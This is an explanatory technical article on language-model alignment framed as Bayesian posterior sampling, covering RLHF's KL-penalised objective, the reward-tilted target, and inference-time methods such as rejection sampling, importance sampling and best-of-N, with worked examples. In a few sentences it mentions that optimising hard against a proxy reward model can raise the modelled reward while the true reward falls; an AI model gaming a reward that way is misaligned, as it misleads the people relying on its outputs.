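# Language-model alignment as posterior sampling: reward-tilted targets and the inference-time methods that approximate them

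## What are base models, reward models and posterior distributions?

A large language model is a probability distribution over text. Aligning it means changing that distribution so that the responses people want become more likely and the ones they object to become less likely. Bayesian statistics can describe this change exactly. The model before alignment is the prior, or starting distribution. A numerical score for each response, called the reward, serves as the evidence. The aligned model is the posterior, which is the prior updated on that evidence. Korbak's (2024) doctoral thesis, *Aligning language models with human preferences*, takes this view and treats alignment as conditioning a pretrained model on evidence about what people prefer.

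This framing is useful because it lets us compare two families of methods by how closely they match the posterior. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), best known from ChatGPT, adjusts the network's weights until the model comes close to the posterior. Other methods keep the weights fixed and use extra computation on each prompt, drawing many responses or revising one repeatedly, so that the output follows the posterior exactly or approximately.

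### Language models as distributions over responses

Language models read and write tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given a prompt x and whatever the response contains so far, the network returns a probability for every token in the vocabulary as the next one. Multiplying these along the response gives the probability of the whole response y:

π0(y|x) = π0(y₁|x) × π0(y₂|x, y₁) × … × π0(y_T|x, y₁, …, y_T−1)

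Such a model is called autoregressive because each prediction depends on the tokens before it. After the prompt "The capital of France is", a network might give probability 0.8 to "Paris", then 0.5 to a full stop, then 0.9 to the special token that ends a response. The response "Paris." then has probability 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.36. The end token turns next-token predictions into a distribution over complete responses of any length. Aboulalaâ (2026) explains in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* that the probabilities of all finite responses add up to one if the model is certain to stop eventually.

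A language model generates text by working through the same product from left to right, drawing a first token, then a second given the first, and so on until the end token. Aboulalaâ shows that this local procedure yields an exact sample from the distribution over whole responses, so sampling from an unmodified language model is easy. Any particular long response is still very improbable. If each of its 100 tokens had probability 0.9, a response would appear about once in 38,000 draws.

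A high probability means that a response is typical of the training text, not that it is correct or welcome. According to Korbak, web text contains insults, private information and falsehoods, and a model trained to imitate it will reproduce them. A typical response to a harmless prompt can also be unwelcome. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, prompts the raw pretrained model Llama 3.1 405B with "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It continues with George W. Bush, then moves on to the governor of Florida, a law on internet gambling and the Gregorian calendar. Tülu 3 405B, which has gone through RLHF and other additional training, names Bush, adds his dates in office and stops.

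Many authors use "base model" only for a raw pretrained network like that Llama. In the Bayesian framing, the base model, π0, is whatever model exists just before the alignment step in question. For RLHF, this is normally a model that has already had some training beyond pretraining, as the pipeline below shows.

### From human choices to a reward

For most prompts nobody can write down a formula for a good response, but people can compare two responses fairly quickly. RLHF therefore starts from pairs. Annotators see two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one, and a second network, the reward model, learns to give each response a number r(x, y) that accounts for those picks. The link between numbers and picks is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons:

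P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r₁ − r₂)))

With rewards of 2 and 1, the formula predicts that annotators will choose the first response 73% of the time. If the second response had a reward of −1, the figure would be 95%. The prediction depends only on the difference between the rewards, so adding 10 to both doesn't change it, and the zero point of the scale is arbitrary.

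The reward model is usually a language model with a small extra layer that outputs a single number. Training minimises the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula gave to the annotator's actual choice. In the 2-against-1 case, the loss is 0.31 if the annotator picked the first response and 1.31 if the second, and the larger loss pushes the two rewards harder towards each other. Over many comparisons, the predicted win probabilities approach the win rates in the human data, as *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) describes. This assumes that every response has one underlying strength and that each human choice is a noisy reading of it. Lambert calls the result a useful approximation. The modelled reward stands in for a "true reward" that nobody measures directly. For mathematics or code, a program that checks the answer can supply the reward instead.

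The full pipeline has three stages. Lambert gives the figures for InstructGPT, the OpenAI model whose recipe became the standard around the time of ChatGPT:

1. Developers fine-tune the pretrained model on examples of instructions and good answers, about 10,000 of them.
2. They collect human comparisons and fit the reward model, in this case on 33,000 prompts.
3. The fine-tuned model writes responses to a further 31,000 prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm changes the weights so that high-scoring responses become more likely.

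Leading developers now run many more rounds than this, with other kinds of training in between, but the third stage still has the same core. It also has a brake. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) sets out the usual version, in which the algorithm works with a penalised reward:

r(x, y) − β [log πθ(y|x) − log π0(y|x)]

Here πθ is the model in training and π0 is the fine-tuned model from the first stage, kept frozen. With β = 0.1, making a response ten times as likely as it was under π0 incurs a penalty of 0.1 × log 10, or about 0.23 units of reward. A larger β keeps πθ closer to π0. Developers want this penalty because the reward model is a proxy, and optimising hard enough against it can raise the modelled reward while the true reward falls.

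### Bayes' rule and the sum over all responses

Bayes' rule describes how probabilities should change given new evidence. Suppose that on rainy days a colleague comes to work by bus 60% of the time, by bicycle 30% and by car 10%. She arrives soaked on 30% of the bus days, 90% of the bicycle days and 5% of the car days. She arrives soaked this rainy morning, and we want to infer how she travelled.

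The first set of percentages is the prior, and the second is the likelihood, which is the probability of the evidence under each hypothesis. Multiplying them gives 0.18 for the bus, 0.27 for the bicycle and 0.005 for the car. Dividing each product by their total, 0.455, makes them sum to one and gives the posterior, which is 40% for the bus, 59% for the bicycle and 1% for the car. The total is called the normalising constant. The bicycle is now more probable than the bus because the evidence fits it three times as well, and the car remains improbable because its prior and likelihood are both low.

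Doubling all three likelihoods would also double the total and leave the posterior unchanged. The weights can therefore be any positive numbers in the right proportions, not just probabilities, which allows a reward to be used in Bayes' rule. For a language model, the hypotheses are the possible responses to a prompt, the base model π0 is the prior, and the exponential of the reward, scaled by β, replaces the likelihood. The posterior is the tilted target, π*, which gives a response high probability if it is likely under the base model and the reward model gives it a high score.

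In the example with three ways of getting to work, the normalising constant was a sum of three terms. For a language model, it is the partition function, Z(x), which has a term for every possible response. Aboulalaâ puts typical vocabularies at 10,000 to 100,000 tokens, which gives between 10⁴⁰⁰ and 10⁵⁰⁰ different strings of 100 tokens. A machine scoring a billion billion strings a second since the Big Bang would have scored fewer than 10³⁶. Almost all the strings are gibberish with negligible prior probability, so estimating Z(x) from samples is conceivable. The estimate is poor when the sum depends on very high-reward responses that the base model rarely generates, because the samples will probably miss them.

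With the base model and the reward model, we can compute how much more probable one response is than another under the target without knowing Z(x), because Z(x) cancels in the ratio. Sampling a response from the target left to right is harder. It requires next-token probabilities, which the target doesn't give directly, and computing them would mean summing over every possible continuation at each step.

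### Two ways for an approximation to be wrong

If the exact posterior is out of reach, one needs a measure of how far a substitute lies from it. The usual choice is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(y) log(P(y) / Q(y))

The KL divergence KL(P‖Q) is the average, over samples from P, of the log of the ratio of P's probability to Q's. It is never negative, and it is zero only when P and Q are the same distribution. The penalty in RLHF is an example, because averaging the bracketed term in the penalised reward over the model's own responses gives KL(πθ‖π0).

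KL divergence is not a true distance, because swapping P and Q changes its value. If P is the target and Q the approximation, KL(P‖Q) is called the forward direction and KL(Q‖P) the reverse. In a made-up example, the target puts 70% of its probability on one kind of good answer (A), 30% on another kind (B) and none on bad answers (C). Comparing two poor approximations of this target shows how much the direction can matter.

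| | A | B | C | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Narrow approximation | 1 | 0 | 0 | infinite | 0.36 |
| Broad approximation | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.69 | infinite |

Forward KL is large when the approximation misses responses that the target produces. It is infinite for the narrow approximation, which never produces B, although the target does so 30% of the time. Reverse KL is large when the approximation often produces responses that the target rarely or never produces. It is infinite for the broad approximation, because half of its responses are bad and the target never produces bad ones. (A real tilted target gives every response some probability, so reverse KL would be large rather than infinite.) Minimising forward KL therefore tends to spread an approximation over everything the target contains, while minimising reverse KL tends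 to concentrate it on part of the target. The literature calls these tendencies "mode-covering" and "mode-seeking", where a mode is a region of high probability.

*CoDMD* (2026), a paper on video generation, proves that if the target consists of separate clusters and the approximation can cover only one, reverse KL is smallest when it covers the heaviest. The divergence then equals minus the logarithm of that cluster's weight, regardless of how many other clusters are missed. In the table, the heaviest cluster has weight 0.7, so the divergence is −log 0.7 ≈ 0.36.

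*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) measured the effect on toy language models that predict each token from the previous one alone. Across eight random base models, training on the penalised reward with a weak penalty (β = 0.02) gave models whose output was valid 99.6% of the time on average, but their forward KL from the target averaged 5.86. The best forward-KL fit within the same family reduced that figure to 0.95, but only 43% of its output was valid. The first model suits someone who wants one usable answer, but it badly distorts the target's full range of answers. Models this small cannot match the target whatever their settings, so they face a sharper trade-off between invalid output and distortion of the target than a large network need face.

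The two tendencies are rules of thumb. *Divergence controls entropy in distillation* (2026), which studies models trained to imitate a larger model, argues that the concentrating effect of reverse KL disappears when the gap between the two models is too wide, though its experiments on large language models did not show the average spreading-out that this would predict. A more important qualification for RLHF comes from *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025), which shows that the intuition does not carry over neatly to reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. The reward, the base model and the penalty together determine the shape of the target. Under common settings, such as a weak penalty, the target is itself narrow, so a model whose answers vary little may be matching it accurately.

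### Fitting an approximation or drawing samples

Statisticians have two broad responses to a posterior they cannot compute. One is variational inference, which picks a family of tractable distributions and searches for the member closest to the posterior. For language models, the family is all the distributions that one network can represent with different weights. The search normally uses reverse KL because its average runs over samples from the approximation, which are easy to get, and the unknown Z(x) adds only a constant that doesn't affect which member is closest. Forward KL would need samples from the target, which *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) notes cannot be drawn.

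Lambert derives that maximising the KL-penalised reward in RLHF is the same as minimising the reverse KL from the tilted target. The RLHF Book's *Lecture 10* points out that this equivalence depends on the penalty. Some current training runs with checkable rewards leave the penalty out.

The other response is to draw samples from the posterior without computing its formula. Suppose the colleague's diary covers 1,000 rainy days: 600 by bus, 300 by bicycle and 100 by car. Crossing out every day on which she arrived dry leaves 180 bus days, 270 bicycle days and 5 car days. A day picked at random from these 455 is an exact draw from the posterior, with no need to divide by 0.455. However, this method discards the other 545 days. If soaked arrivals were one in a million, the diary would need millions of entries to yield a handful of useful ones. Most of the ingenuity in sampling methods goes into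 avoiding that kind of waste.

Fitting an approximation to the posterior takes a lot of computation once, after which drawing each response takes little, which is what statisticians mean by amortised. However, drawing more responses does not reduce the approximation's errors. A sampling method repeats its computation for every prompt, but many such methods can get arbitrarily close to the posterior if they run for long enough.

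The word "inference" has two meanings in this subject. In statistics, it means working out what the evidence implies, as in Bayesian inference. Engineers use it for running a trained model to produce output, and Aboulalaâ, writing as a probabilist, also titles his account of text generation "inference phase". "Inference time" is when a trained model answers a prompt. RLHF carries out approximate Bayesian inference during training, so the model only has to generate text at inference time, whereas sampling methods do their Bayesian inference at inference time.

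## Why is reinforcement learning from human feedback a form of Bayesian inference?

The distribution that maximises RLHF's penalised reward is exactly the tilted target. This result takes only a few lines of algebra to derive, and it gives RLHF a prior and a posterior, although neither appears in the penalised reward itself. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) argue in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that this also explains why RLHF works.

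Averaging the penalised reward over the responses of a candidate model π gives the quantity that RLHF tries to maximise:

J(π) = E_π[r(y)] − β KL(π‖π0)

E_π is the average over responses drawn from π. The prompt x is fixed throughout, so the formulas omit it. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) describes this maximisation problem as central to several alignment techniques.

A prompt with only four possible responses is small enough to work through by hand. Responses A and B begin with the token u, and C and D begin with the token v. With β = 1, the numbers are:

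| Response | First token | Base probability π0 | Reward r | exp(r/β) | π0 × exp(r/β) | Target π* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | u | 0.60 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.600 | 0.228 |
| B | u | 0.30 | 1 | 2.72 | 0.815 | 0.310 |
| C | v | 0.09 | 2 | 7.39 | 0.665 | 0.253 |
| D | v | 0.01 | 4 | 54.60 | 0.546 | 0.208 |

The products in the sixth column add up to Z = 2.626, and dividing each product by Z gives the target. The probability of D, the best response, rises from 1% under the base model to about 20% under the target. A has the lowest reward but still has a 23% probability under the target because its probability under the base model is so high. The probability that a response starts with v rises from 10% under the base model to 46% under the target.

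### Deriving the identity

The derivation starts from the definition of the target, π*(y) = π0(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives:

r(y) = β log Z + β log π*(y) − β log π0(y)

Substituting this into the penalised reward makes the two π0 terms cancel:

r(y) − β [log π(y) − log π0(y)] = β log Z − β [log π(y) − log π*(y)]

This holds for every single response. Averaging over responses from π turns each bracket into a KL divergence:

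E_π[r] − β KL(π‖π0) = β log Z − β KL(π‖π*)

The term β log Z is the same for every candidate model, so the objective rises only when the KL divergence between π and π* falls. That divergence is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the maximum is β log Z, and only π* reaches it. If a network cannot represent π* exactly, its optimum is the distribution it can represent that is closest to π* in reverse KL.

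Korbak's thesis proves both statements and notes that Ziegler and colleagues had mentioned the optimum in an early RLHF paper (2019) without deriving it. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) traces the formula to work in information theory from 1966 and 1975. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) points out that the proof is mathematically the same as the one that justifies variational inference.

Four candidate models for the example show the identity at work:

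| Candidate model | Average reward | KL from base model | Objective | KL from target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.520 | 0 | 0.520 | 0.446 |
| Target | 1.648 | 0.683 | 0.966 | 0 |
| Always B | 1 | 1.204 | −0.204 | 1.170 |
| Always D | 4 | 4.605 | −0.605 | 1.571 |

In every row, the last two columns add up to 0.966, which is log Z. The base model falls short of the maximum by 0.446, which is exactly KL(π0‖π*). A model that always gives the best response has by far the highest average reward, but after the penalty is subtracted it scores lower than the unchanged base model.

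No model can beat the target because, under the target, every response has the same penalised reward. For A it is 0 − log(0.228/0.60) = 0.966, and for D it is 4 − log(0.208/0.01) = 0.966. B and C have the same value, so moving a little probability from one response to another gains nothing. Under the base model, the penalised rewards are 0, 1, 2 and 4, so moving probability from A to D raises the average penalised reward. Fan (2026), in *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens*, derives the target by setting derivatives to zero, and the resulting equation expresses this equality.

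### The objective as a lower bound

Dividing the identity by β gives:

E_π[r]/β − KL(π‖π0) = log Z − KL(π‖π*) ≤ log Z

Statisticians call the normalising constant in Bayes' rule (0.455 for the soaked colleague) the "evidence", because it is the overall probability of what they observed. The left-hand side can never exceed the logarithm of the evidence, so it is called the evidence lower bound, or ELBO. Variational inference maximises an ELBO, and RLHF maximises this one multiplied by the constant β.

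Korbak and colleagues derive the bound from the other end. Z is the average of exp(r/β) over the base model's responses. It is also an average over the responses of any other model π, provided that each term carries the correction π0/π:

log Z = log E_π[exp(r/β) π0/π] ≥ E_π[r/β + log π0 − log π]

The inequality holds because the logarithm of an average is at least as large as the average of the logarithms (Jensen's inequality). The right-hand side is the RLHF objective divided by β.

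Developers can estimate the objective from samples, but they don't know log Z. When the objective rises, they can therefore infer that the model is getting closer to the target, but not how far away it still is. From the base model's value of 0.52 alone, they couldn't tell whether the remaining gap was 0.446 or ten times that.

### Turning a reward into evidence

Bayes' rule updates a prior on an event, and so far the example has only rewards. One can invent a suitable event. Suppose that an imaginary judge either approves a response or doesn't, with this probability of approval:

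P(approved | y) = exp((r(y) − r_max)/β)

Here r_max is the highest reward any response can get, which is 4 in the example. The judge always approves D, and approves C 13.5% of the time, B 5.0% and A 1.8%. Out of 10,000 responses from the base model, the judge would approve about 110 As, 149 Bs, 122 Cs and 100 Ds. These 481 responses match the proportions of the target. So π* is a posterior, the distribution of the base model's responses given that the judge approved them.

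The formula subtracts r_max because a probability cannot exceed one. If rewards had no upper limit, no subtraction could guarantee this, and the imaginary event would not exist. Korbak and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming that rewards are always negative. This is a mild assumption, since any cap on response length leaves a finite number of responses, so there is a highest reward to subtract. The event can also be dropped, since Bayes' rule works with any positive weights as long as the sum Z is finite. Fan therefore describes a generalised Bayes update with a "pseudo-likelihood".

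The imaginary judge comes from control theory. *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference* (Levine, 2018) brought together about a decade of work on agents, such as robots, that take a series of actions. At each step, an imaginary yes-or-no variable records whether the action was optimal, and the probability of "yes" is the exponential of the reward. One then assumes "yes" at every step and infers which actions the agent took. Levine admits that the exponential can look like a "peculiar and arbitrary choice" but justifies it by the posterior it produces, in which the probability of a course of action falls exponentially as its total reward falls.

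When outcomes depend partly on chance, assuming success leads an agent to take too many risks, because it makes lucky outcomes look more probable than they are. Levine corrects this by holding the environment's probabilities fixed and letting only the agent's choices change. A language model writing a single response doesn't need the correction, because adding a token to the text has no random consequences. The correction matters again if the model searches the web or receives a user's replies between its turns.

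Several features of this "evidence" are choices, because nobody observes the imaginary judge. One could instead condition on a more realistic event, that an annotator prefers the response to an alternative with reward 1. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, this event has probability 0.27, 0.50, 0.73 and 0.95 for A, B, C and D. With the same prior and rewards as before, the posterior is now 0.42, 0.39, 0.17 and 0.02. D receives 2% instead of 21% because the win probability levels off near one as the reward grows, while the exponential keeps growing. Both calculations apply Bayes' rule correctly, so the choice between them has to be made on other grounds.

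The value of β is a choice too. With β = 0.1, the weight exp(r/β) is exp(r) to the tenth power, as if ten independent judges had each approved the response. The annotators' comparisons don't indicate how many judges to assume, and Korbak describes β as a hyperparameter "without a clear meaning". *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) describes the effect as the strength of the update, which is modest when the penalty is strong. In the example, D has 5% of the target at β = 2, 21% at β = 1, 79% at β = 0.5 and 99.7% at β = 0.25. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) observes that as β approaches zero, the target concentrates on the highest-reward responses that the base model can produce.

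*Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference* (2020) criticises the exponentiated-reward approach as an account of learning to control an unknown system. The criticism applies less to a language model with a fixed reward model, because there is no unknown system to explore. However, the posterior over responses does not account for a related uncertainty about whether the reward model is right.

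### What happens without the penalty

Without the KL term, the objective is the average reward, and the best model in the example is the one that always answers D. The optimum puts all its probability on the highest-scoring response, or on several if they tie, which Korbak and colleagues call distribution collapse. They distinguish it from reward hacking and poor exploration. Even if the reward model were perfect and training tried every response, any probability on the second-best response would still lower the objective.

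*A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation* (Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman, 2020) trained GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, with a reward of 1 for text that met a condition and 0 for text that didn't. It tested 17 conditions, including required words, topics and a very positive tone. Reinforcement learning without a penalty quickly reached high rewards, but the model moved far from GPT-2 and its text became repetitive. One condition required the word "Paris", which GPT-2 used in about one sample in 2,000. The trained model repeated the word as often as possible, although a single mention already earned the full reward.

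In the "Paris" case, unlike the four-response example, countless fluent texts tie for the highest reward because they all mention Paris. A model that wrote like GPT-2 but always mentioned Paris would therefore score a perfect 1, and so would a model that repeated "Paris" endlessly. The unpenalised objective is the same for both, so the details of the training process determine which kind of model results. Even a tiny KL penalty breaks the tie in favour of the model closest to GPT-2.

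Korbak and colleagues argue that a full distribution is useful even for tasks such as translation, where a user may want only the single best answer, because it shows how uncertain the model is. They add that the single most probable output is often poor, and that methods using many samples can improve on it. Someone who wants varied outputs could also build variety into the reward. Whether the tilted target is the right one is a separate dispute.

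### Choosing a target and approximating it

Korbak and colleagues argue that the main advantage of the Bayesian framing is that it divides alignment into two tasks: specifying the distribution one wants, and generating responses from it or from something close to it. Either can fail without the other. Better training toward a wrong target only reproduces the mistake more faithfully, and changing the reward may not help if the problem is a poor approximation.

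The target can also take a form other than a reward tilt. For example, to build a chatbot that never swears but otherwise talks as before, one can multiply π0 by 0 for every response with a swear word and by 1 for every other response, then renormalise. This keeps the relative probabilities of the permitted responses unchanged.

Khalifa and colleagues had already organised their method around this division. They first wrote down a target and then trained a network to approach it by minimising forward KL. Their targets could include conditions on the output as a whole, such as that half of all generated biographies be about women. A standard reward cannot easily express this, since it scores one response at a time. Among all distributions that meet the condition, the method picks the one with the smallest KL divergence from the base model. The solution has a familiar form:

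target(y) ∝ π0(y) exp(λ φ(y))

Here φ(y) is 1 if the biography is about a woman and 0 otherwise, and λφ replaces r/β in the tilted target. The condition determines λ, which gives it a clear meaning that β lacks. A version of GPT-2 fine-tuned on Wikipedia biographies wrote about women 7.4% of the time. Raising this to 50% requires λ = log(0.926/0.074) ≈ 2.53, which multiplies the probability of each biography about a woman by 12.5 relative to the others.

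After training, about 36% of the biographies were about women, 14 percentage points short of the 50% target. Since the condition was explicit, the shortfall must come from approximation error, either in estimating λ or in training the network.

The same experiments show that a KL penalty alone does not prevent repetition. When the condition was a very positive tone, two texts made up 80% of the 10,000 samples from a model trained by reinforcement learning with this penalty. With rewards of only 0 and 1, the tilted target preserves the base model's relative probabilities among texts with a reward of 1. So unless GPT-2's own positive texts were mostly those two, the target was not this repetitive, and training failed to reach it. GX-Chen and colleagues identified a different fault, in which common settings make the target itself narrow.

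Several methods can approximate the same target. Fan shows that one can draw responses from the base model, weight each by exp(r/β), and train on them as ordinary examples. This minimises forward KL from the same π* that RLHF approximates by minimising reverse KL. In Fan's experiments on Qwen3 models with matched budgets, the method performed about as well as standard baselines.

Korbak and colleagues also draw a stronger conclusion from the Bayesian framing, that the KL term accounts for RLHF's success and that reinforcement learning is an inadequate framework for the problem. They argue that reinforcement learning degenerates without a KL term, while the method of Khalifa and colleagues works well without maximising a reward. The first half of the argument is solid, but the second rests on a more mixed comparison, in which Khalifa and colleagues' method produced more varied text and trained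 more steadily than penalised reinforcement learning but earned slightly lower rewards. Reinforcement learning also remains useful for methods that match a target distribution. Korbak's thesis finds that a standard reinforcement-learning technique for reducing noise in training improves these methods.

### From the objective to actual training

The identity is exact for the objective, but Fan cautions that practical RLHF algorithms optimise approximations to that objective and may not reach π*. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that their account gives little guidance on settings such as β. They also say it doesn't yet explain why average reward grows roughly in line with the square root of KL(πθ‖π0) during RLHF training, as Bai and colleagues (2022) found. If the base model's rewards are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, the tilted target has this property, because its average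 reward exceeds the base model's by σ√(2 KL(π*‖π0)) for any β. However, this formula applies to optimal policies, whereas Bai and colleagues measured models partway through training.

According to *Conditioning Predictive Models*, an explicit KL penalty often changes little compared with stopping training once the model has reached a chosen KL divergence from the base model. The identity may explain why. Suppose each training step maximises reward minus a penalty of strength b for moving away from the previous step's model. By the same derivation, each step multiplies the current probabilities by exp(r/b) and renormalises. After k steps, the model is proportional to π0 exp(kr/b), which is the tilted target with β = b/k, even though no step after the first penalises distance from the base model.

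In the four-response example, two such steps with b = 2 reach exactly the target for β = 1, and further steps move the model closer to always answering D. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard algorithm for RLHF, has a step-by-step KL term of this kind. Its steps are noisy and incomplete, so a real model will follow this path only loosely. To the extent that it does, the number of steps plays the role of β, even in current training that drops the explicit penalty.

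## How close do best-of-N and other whole-response methods come to the target?

The simplest sampling methods draw several complete responses from the base model, score each with the reward model and use the scores to choose what to return. The computation required depends mainly on the number of draws, which Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) use to measure the efficiency of such methods in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*

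Four standard methods work this way but use the scores differently. Rejection sampling gives exact samples from the target but may need very many draws to produce one. Self-normalised importance sampling and soft best-of-N approach the target as the number of draws, N, grows. Best-of-N, the most widely used, does not converge to the target, though it can come fairly close at a well-chosen N.

In the four-response example, responses A, B, C and D have base probabilities of 0.60, 0.30, 0.09 and 0.01 and rewards of 0, 1, 2 and 4. With β = 1, their target probabilities are 0.228, 0.310, 0.253 and 0.208. D causes most of the difficulty in matching the target, because its target probability is about 21 times its base probability.

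### Rejection sampling

Rejection sampling turns the imaginary judge into a procedure. It needs a number R that no reward exceeds:

1. Draw a response y from the base model.
2. Accept it with probability exp((r(y) − R)/β).
3. If it fails, discard it and start again.

The accepted responses are exact samples from π*, as were those the judge approved. On average the procedure accepts a fraction Z exp(−R/β) of its draws. With R = 4, this fraction is 4.8%, the same as the judge's approval rate, so each accepted response takes about 21 draws. D's target probability is also about 21 times its base probability. This is the highest such ratio of any response, and it determines the average number of draws per accepted response, whichever response is accepted.

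In practice, R is hard to choose. A reward model can usually output any number, so developers rarely know its maximum over all responses. Setting R = 6 in the example keeps the samples exact but raises the average number of draws to 154. Setting R = 2 lowers it to 3.4, but the formula then gives D an acceptance probability of 7.4. Since a probability can't exceed 1, the procedure simply accepts D whenever it is drawn, and D makes up 3.4% of the output instead of 21%. Setting R too low therefore makes the highest-reward responses appear too rarely.

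Some authors use "rejection sampling" for a simpler procedure, which draws responses until one reaches a fixed reward threshold. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) calls this "rewind-and-repeat". It also samples exactly from a posterior, but a different one, the base model conditioned on the reward being at least the threshold. With a threshold of 2, it returns only C (90% of the time) and D (10%). It takes 10 draws on average, and its KL divergence from the base model is log 10 ≈ 2.30.

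### Importance weights and effective sample size

Rejection sampling throws most of its draws away. Self-normalised importance sampling keeps them all and gives each a weight:

w_i = exp(r(y_i)/β) / Σ_j exp(r(y_j)/β)

The weighted draws can be used to estimate averages under the target π*. For example, the weighted average length of the draws estimates the average length of responses under π*. Computing it involves dividing by the sum of the weights, and that sum divided by N is an estimate of Z. Error in the estimate of Z biases the result when N is small, but the weighted average converges to the true average as N grows.

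Uneven weights make the sample less informative than its size suggests. Statisticians summarise this with the effective sample size, roughly the number of independent draws from the target that would give an equally precise estimate. The usual formula is 1/Σ w_i², which gives N when all weights are equal and 1 when a single draw has all the weight. For large N, it approaches N divided by

C = E_π*[π*(y)/π0(y)]

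Huang and colleagues use this quantity to measure coverage, or how well the base model covers the responses another model favours. In the example, C is 5.4, so 100 draws are equivalent to about 18 samples from the target. D contributes 4.3 of the 5.4, though it makes up only a fifth of the target.

Importance sampling needs fewer draws than the 21 that rejection sampling needs, because C is the average of the ratio π*/π0 over the target, whereas the ratio's largest value sets the number of draws for rejection sampling. The two figures aren't interchangeable, because rejection sampling produces a response from exactly the target distribution, while importance sampling produces a weighted collection that only approximates it.

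The effective sample size computed from the weights can also be misleadingly high. A batch of 100 draws has a 37% chance of containing no D. In a typical batch without D, the formula gives about 57, three times the correct figure, even though the batch is missing a fifth of the target.

### Soft best-of-N

A chatbot has to return one response, not a weighted collection, so it can pick one of the N draws at random, with probability equal to its weight. Verdun and colleagues (2025) propose this method, soft best-of-N, in *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment*. When β is very large, the choice is nearly uniform and the output follows the base model, but as β approaches zero, the method almost always picks the highest-scoring draw, as in ordinary best-of-N.

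For a fixed β, the output converges to the target. Verdun and colleagues prove that

KL(π*‖soft best-of-N) ≤ log(1 + CV²/N)

where CV² is the variance of exp(r/β) under the base model divided by the square of its mean. This is the coverage figure again, since CV² = C − 1. In the example it is 4.4, so the bound is 0.75 for N = 4 and 0.04 for N = 100.

Enumerating every possible batch of four draws gives the exact distribution for N = 4, which is 0.375, 0.391, 0.199 and 0.035. Its divergence from the target, measured in the same direction as in the bound, is 0.24. The shortfall in D is unavoidable at this N because a batch of four contains a D only 3.9% of the time, and a selection rule can only return a response that was drawn. Any rule would need at least 24 draws to return D 21% of the time.

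The number of draws needed rises steeply as β falls. For rewards between 0 and 1, Verdun and colleagues derive a simpler bound, sinh²(1/(2β))/N, for the worst case over all base models. Bringing this bound down to 0.1 takes 14 draws at β = 0.5 and about 55,000 at β = 0.1.

They also show that the average reward falls short of the target's by a fraction of at most M/(M + N), where M + 1 is the largest value of π*/π0. In the example, M + 1 is 20.8, which is also the average number of draws rejection sampling needs to accept one response, so with N = 100 the shortfall is at most 17%.

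The paper also claims that the 1/N rate for KL divergence cannot be improved in general, which looks doubtful. For two equally likely responses with rewards of 0 and 1, and β = 1, the divergence from the target is 0.030 for N = 2, 0.0066 for N = 4 and 0.0015 for N = 8. Each doubling of N cuts it by a factor of more than four, which suggests a rate of about 1/N². This is expected with a finite set of responses, because the error in each probability shrinks like 1/N and KL divergence grows with the square of small errors. The upper bound still holds, but it probably overestimates the divergence once N is well above C.

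### Best-of-N

Best-of-N returns the draw with the highest reward and has no β to set. Developers use it to answer prompts and to generate training examples, as Meta did for Llama 2.

Its output distribution follows from a short argument, which Beirami and colleagues give in full. Let F(y) be the probability that a single draw from the base model scores no higher than y. The best of N draws scores no higher than y only if all N of them do, which has probability F(y)^N. Let F⁻(y) be the probability that a single draw scores strictly lower. If no two responses have the same reward, then

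P(best-of-N returns y) = F(y)^N − F⁻(y)^N

In the example, F is 0.6, 0.9, 0.99 and 1 for A, B, C and D. The fourth powers are 0.130, 0.656, 0.961 and 1, and taking differences gives 0.130, 0.527, 0.304 and 0.039. The same calculation for other values of N gives:

| N | A | B | C | D | KL from base model | Bound on that KL | KL from target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.600 | 0.300 | 0.090 | 0.010 | 0 | 0 | 0.446 |
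| 3 | 0.216 | 0.513 | 0.241 | 0.030 | 0.325 | 0.432 | 0.176 |
| 4 | 0.130 | 0.527 | 0.304 | 0.039 | 0.523 | 0.636 | 0.195 |
| 16 | 0.000 | 0.185 | 0.666 | 0.149 | 1.643 | 1.835 | 0.497 |
| 100 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.366 | 0.634 | 3.144 | 3.615 | 0.842 |
| 1,000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 1.000 | 4.605 | 5.909 | 1.570 |

Best-of-N comes closest to the target at N = 3, then moves away and approaches a model that always answers D. Soft best-of-N would keep approaching the target with more draws, but its advantage appears only when there are enough of them. At N = 4 the two methods are about equally far from the target, with divergences (measured as in the last column) of 0.165 for soft best-of-4 and 0.195 for best-of-4.

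Best-of-N misses the target because it uses only the order of the rewards. If D's reward were 2.1 or 400 instead of 4, the table's output columns would stay the same, but the target would change greatly. As a result, best-of-4 penalizes the common bad response too much and favors the rare excellent one too little. Relative to the base model, it multiplies the odds of B over A by 8.1, while the target multiplies them by 2.7. It multiplies the odds of D over C by 1.2, while the target multiplies them by 7.4.

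When a model has a huge number of responses, each with a tiny probability, the formula simplifies. Best-of-N then multiplies the base probability of y by about

N F(y)^(N−1) = N exp((N − 1) log F(y))

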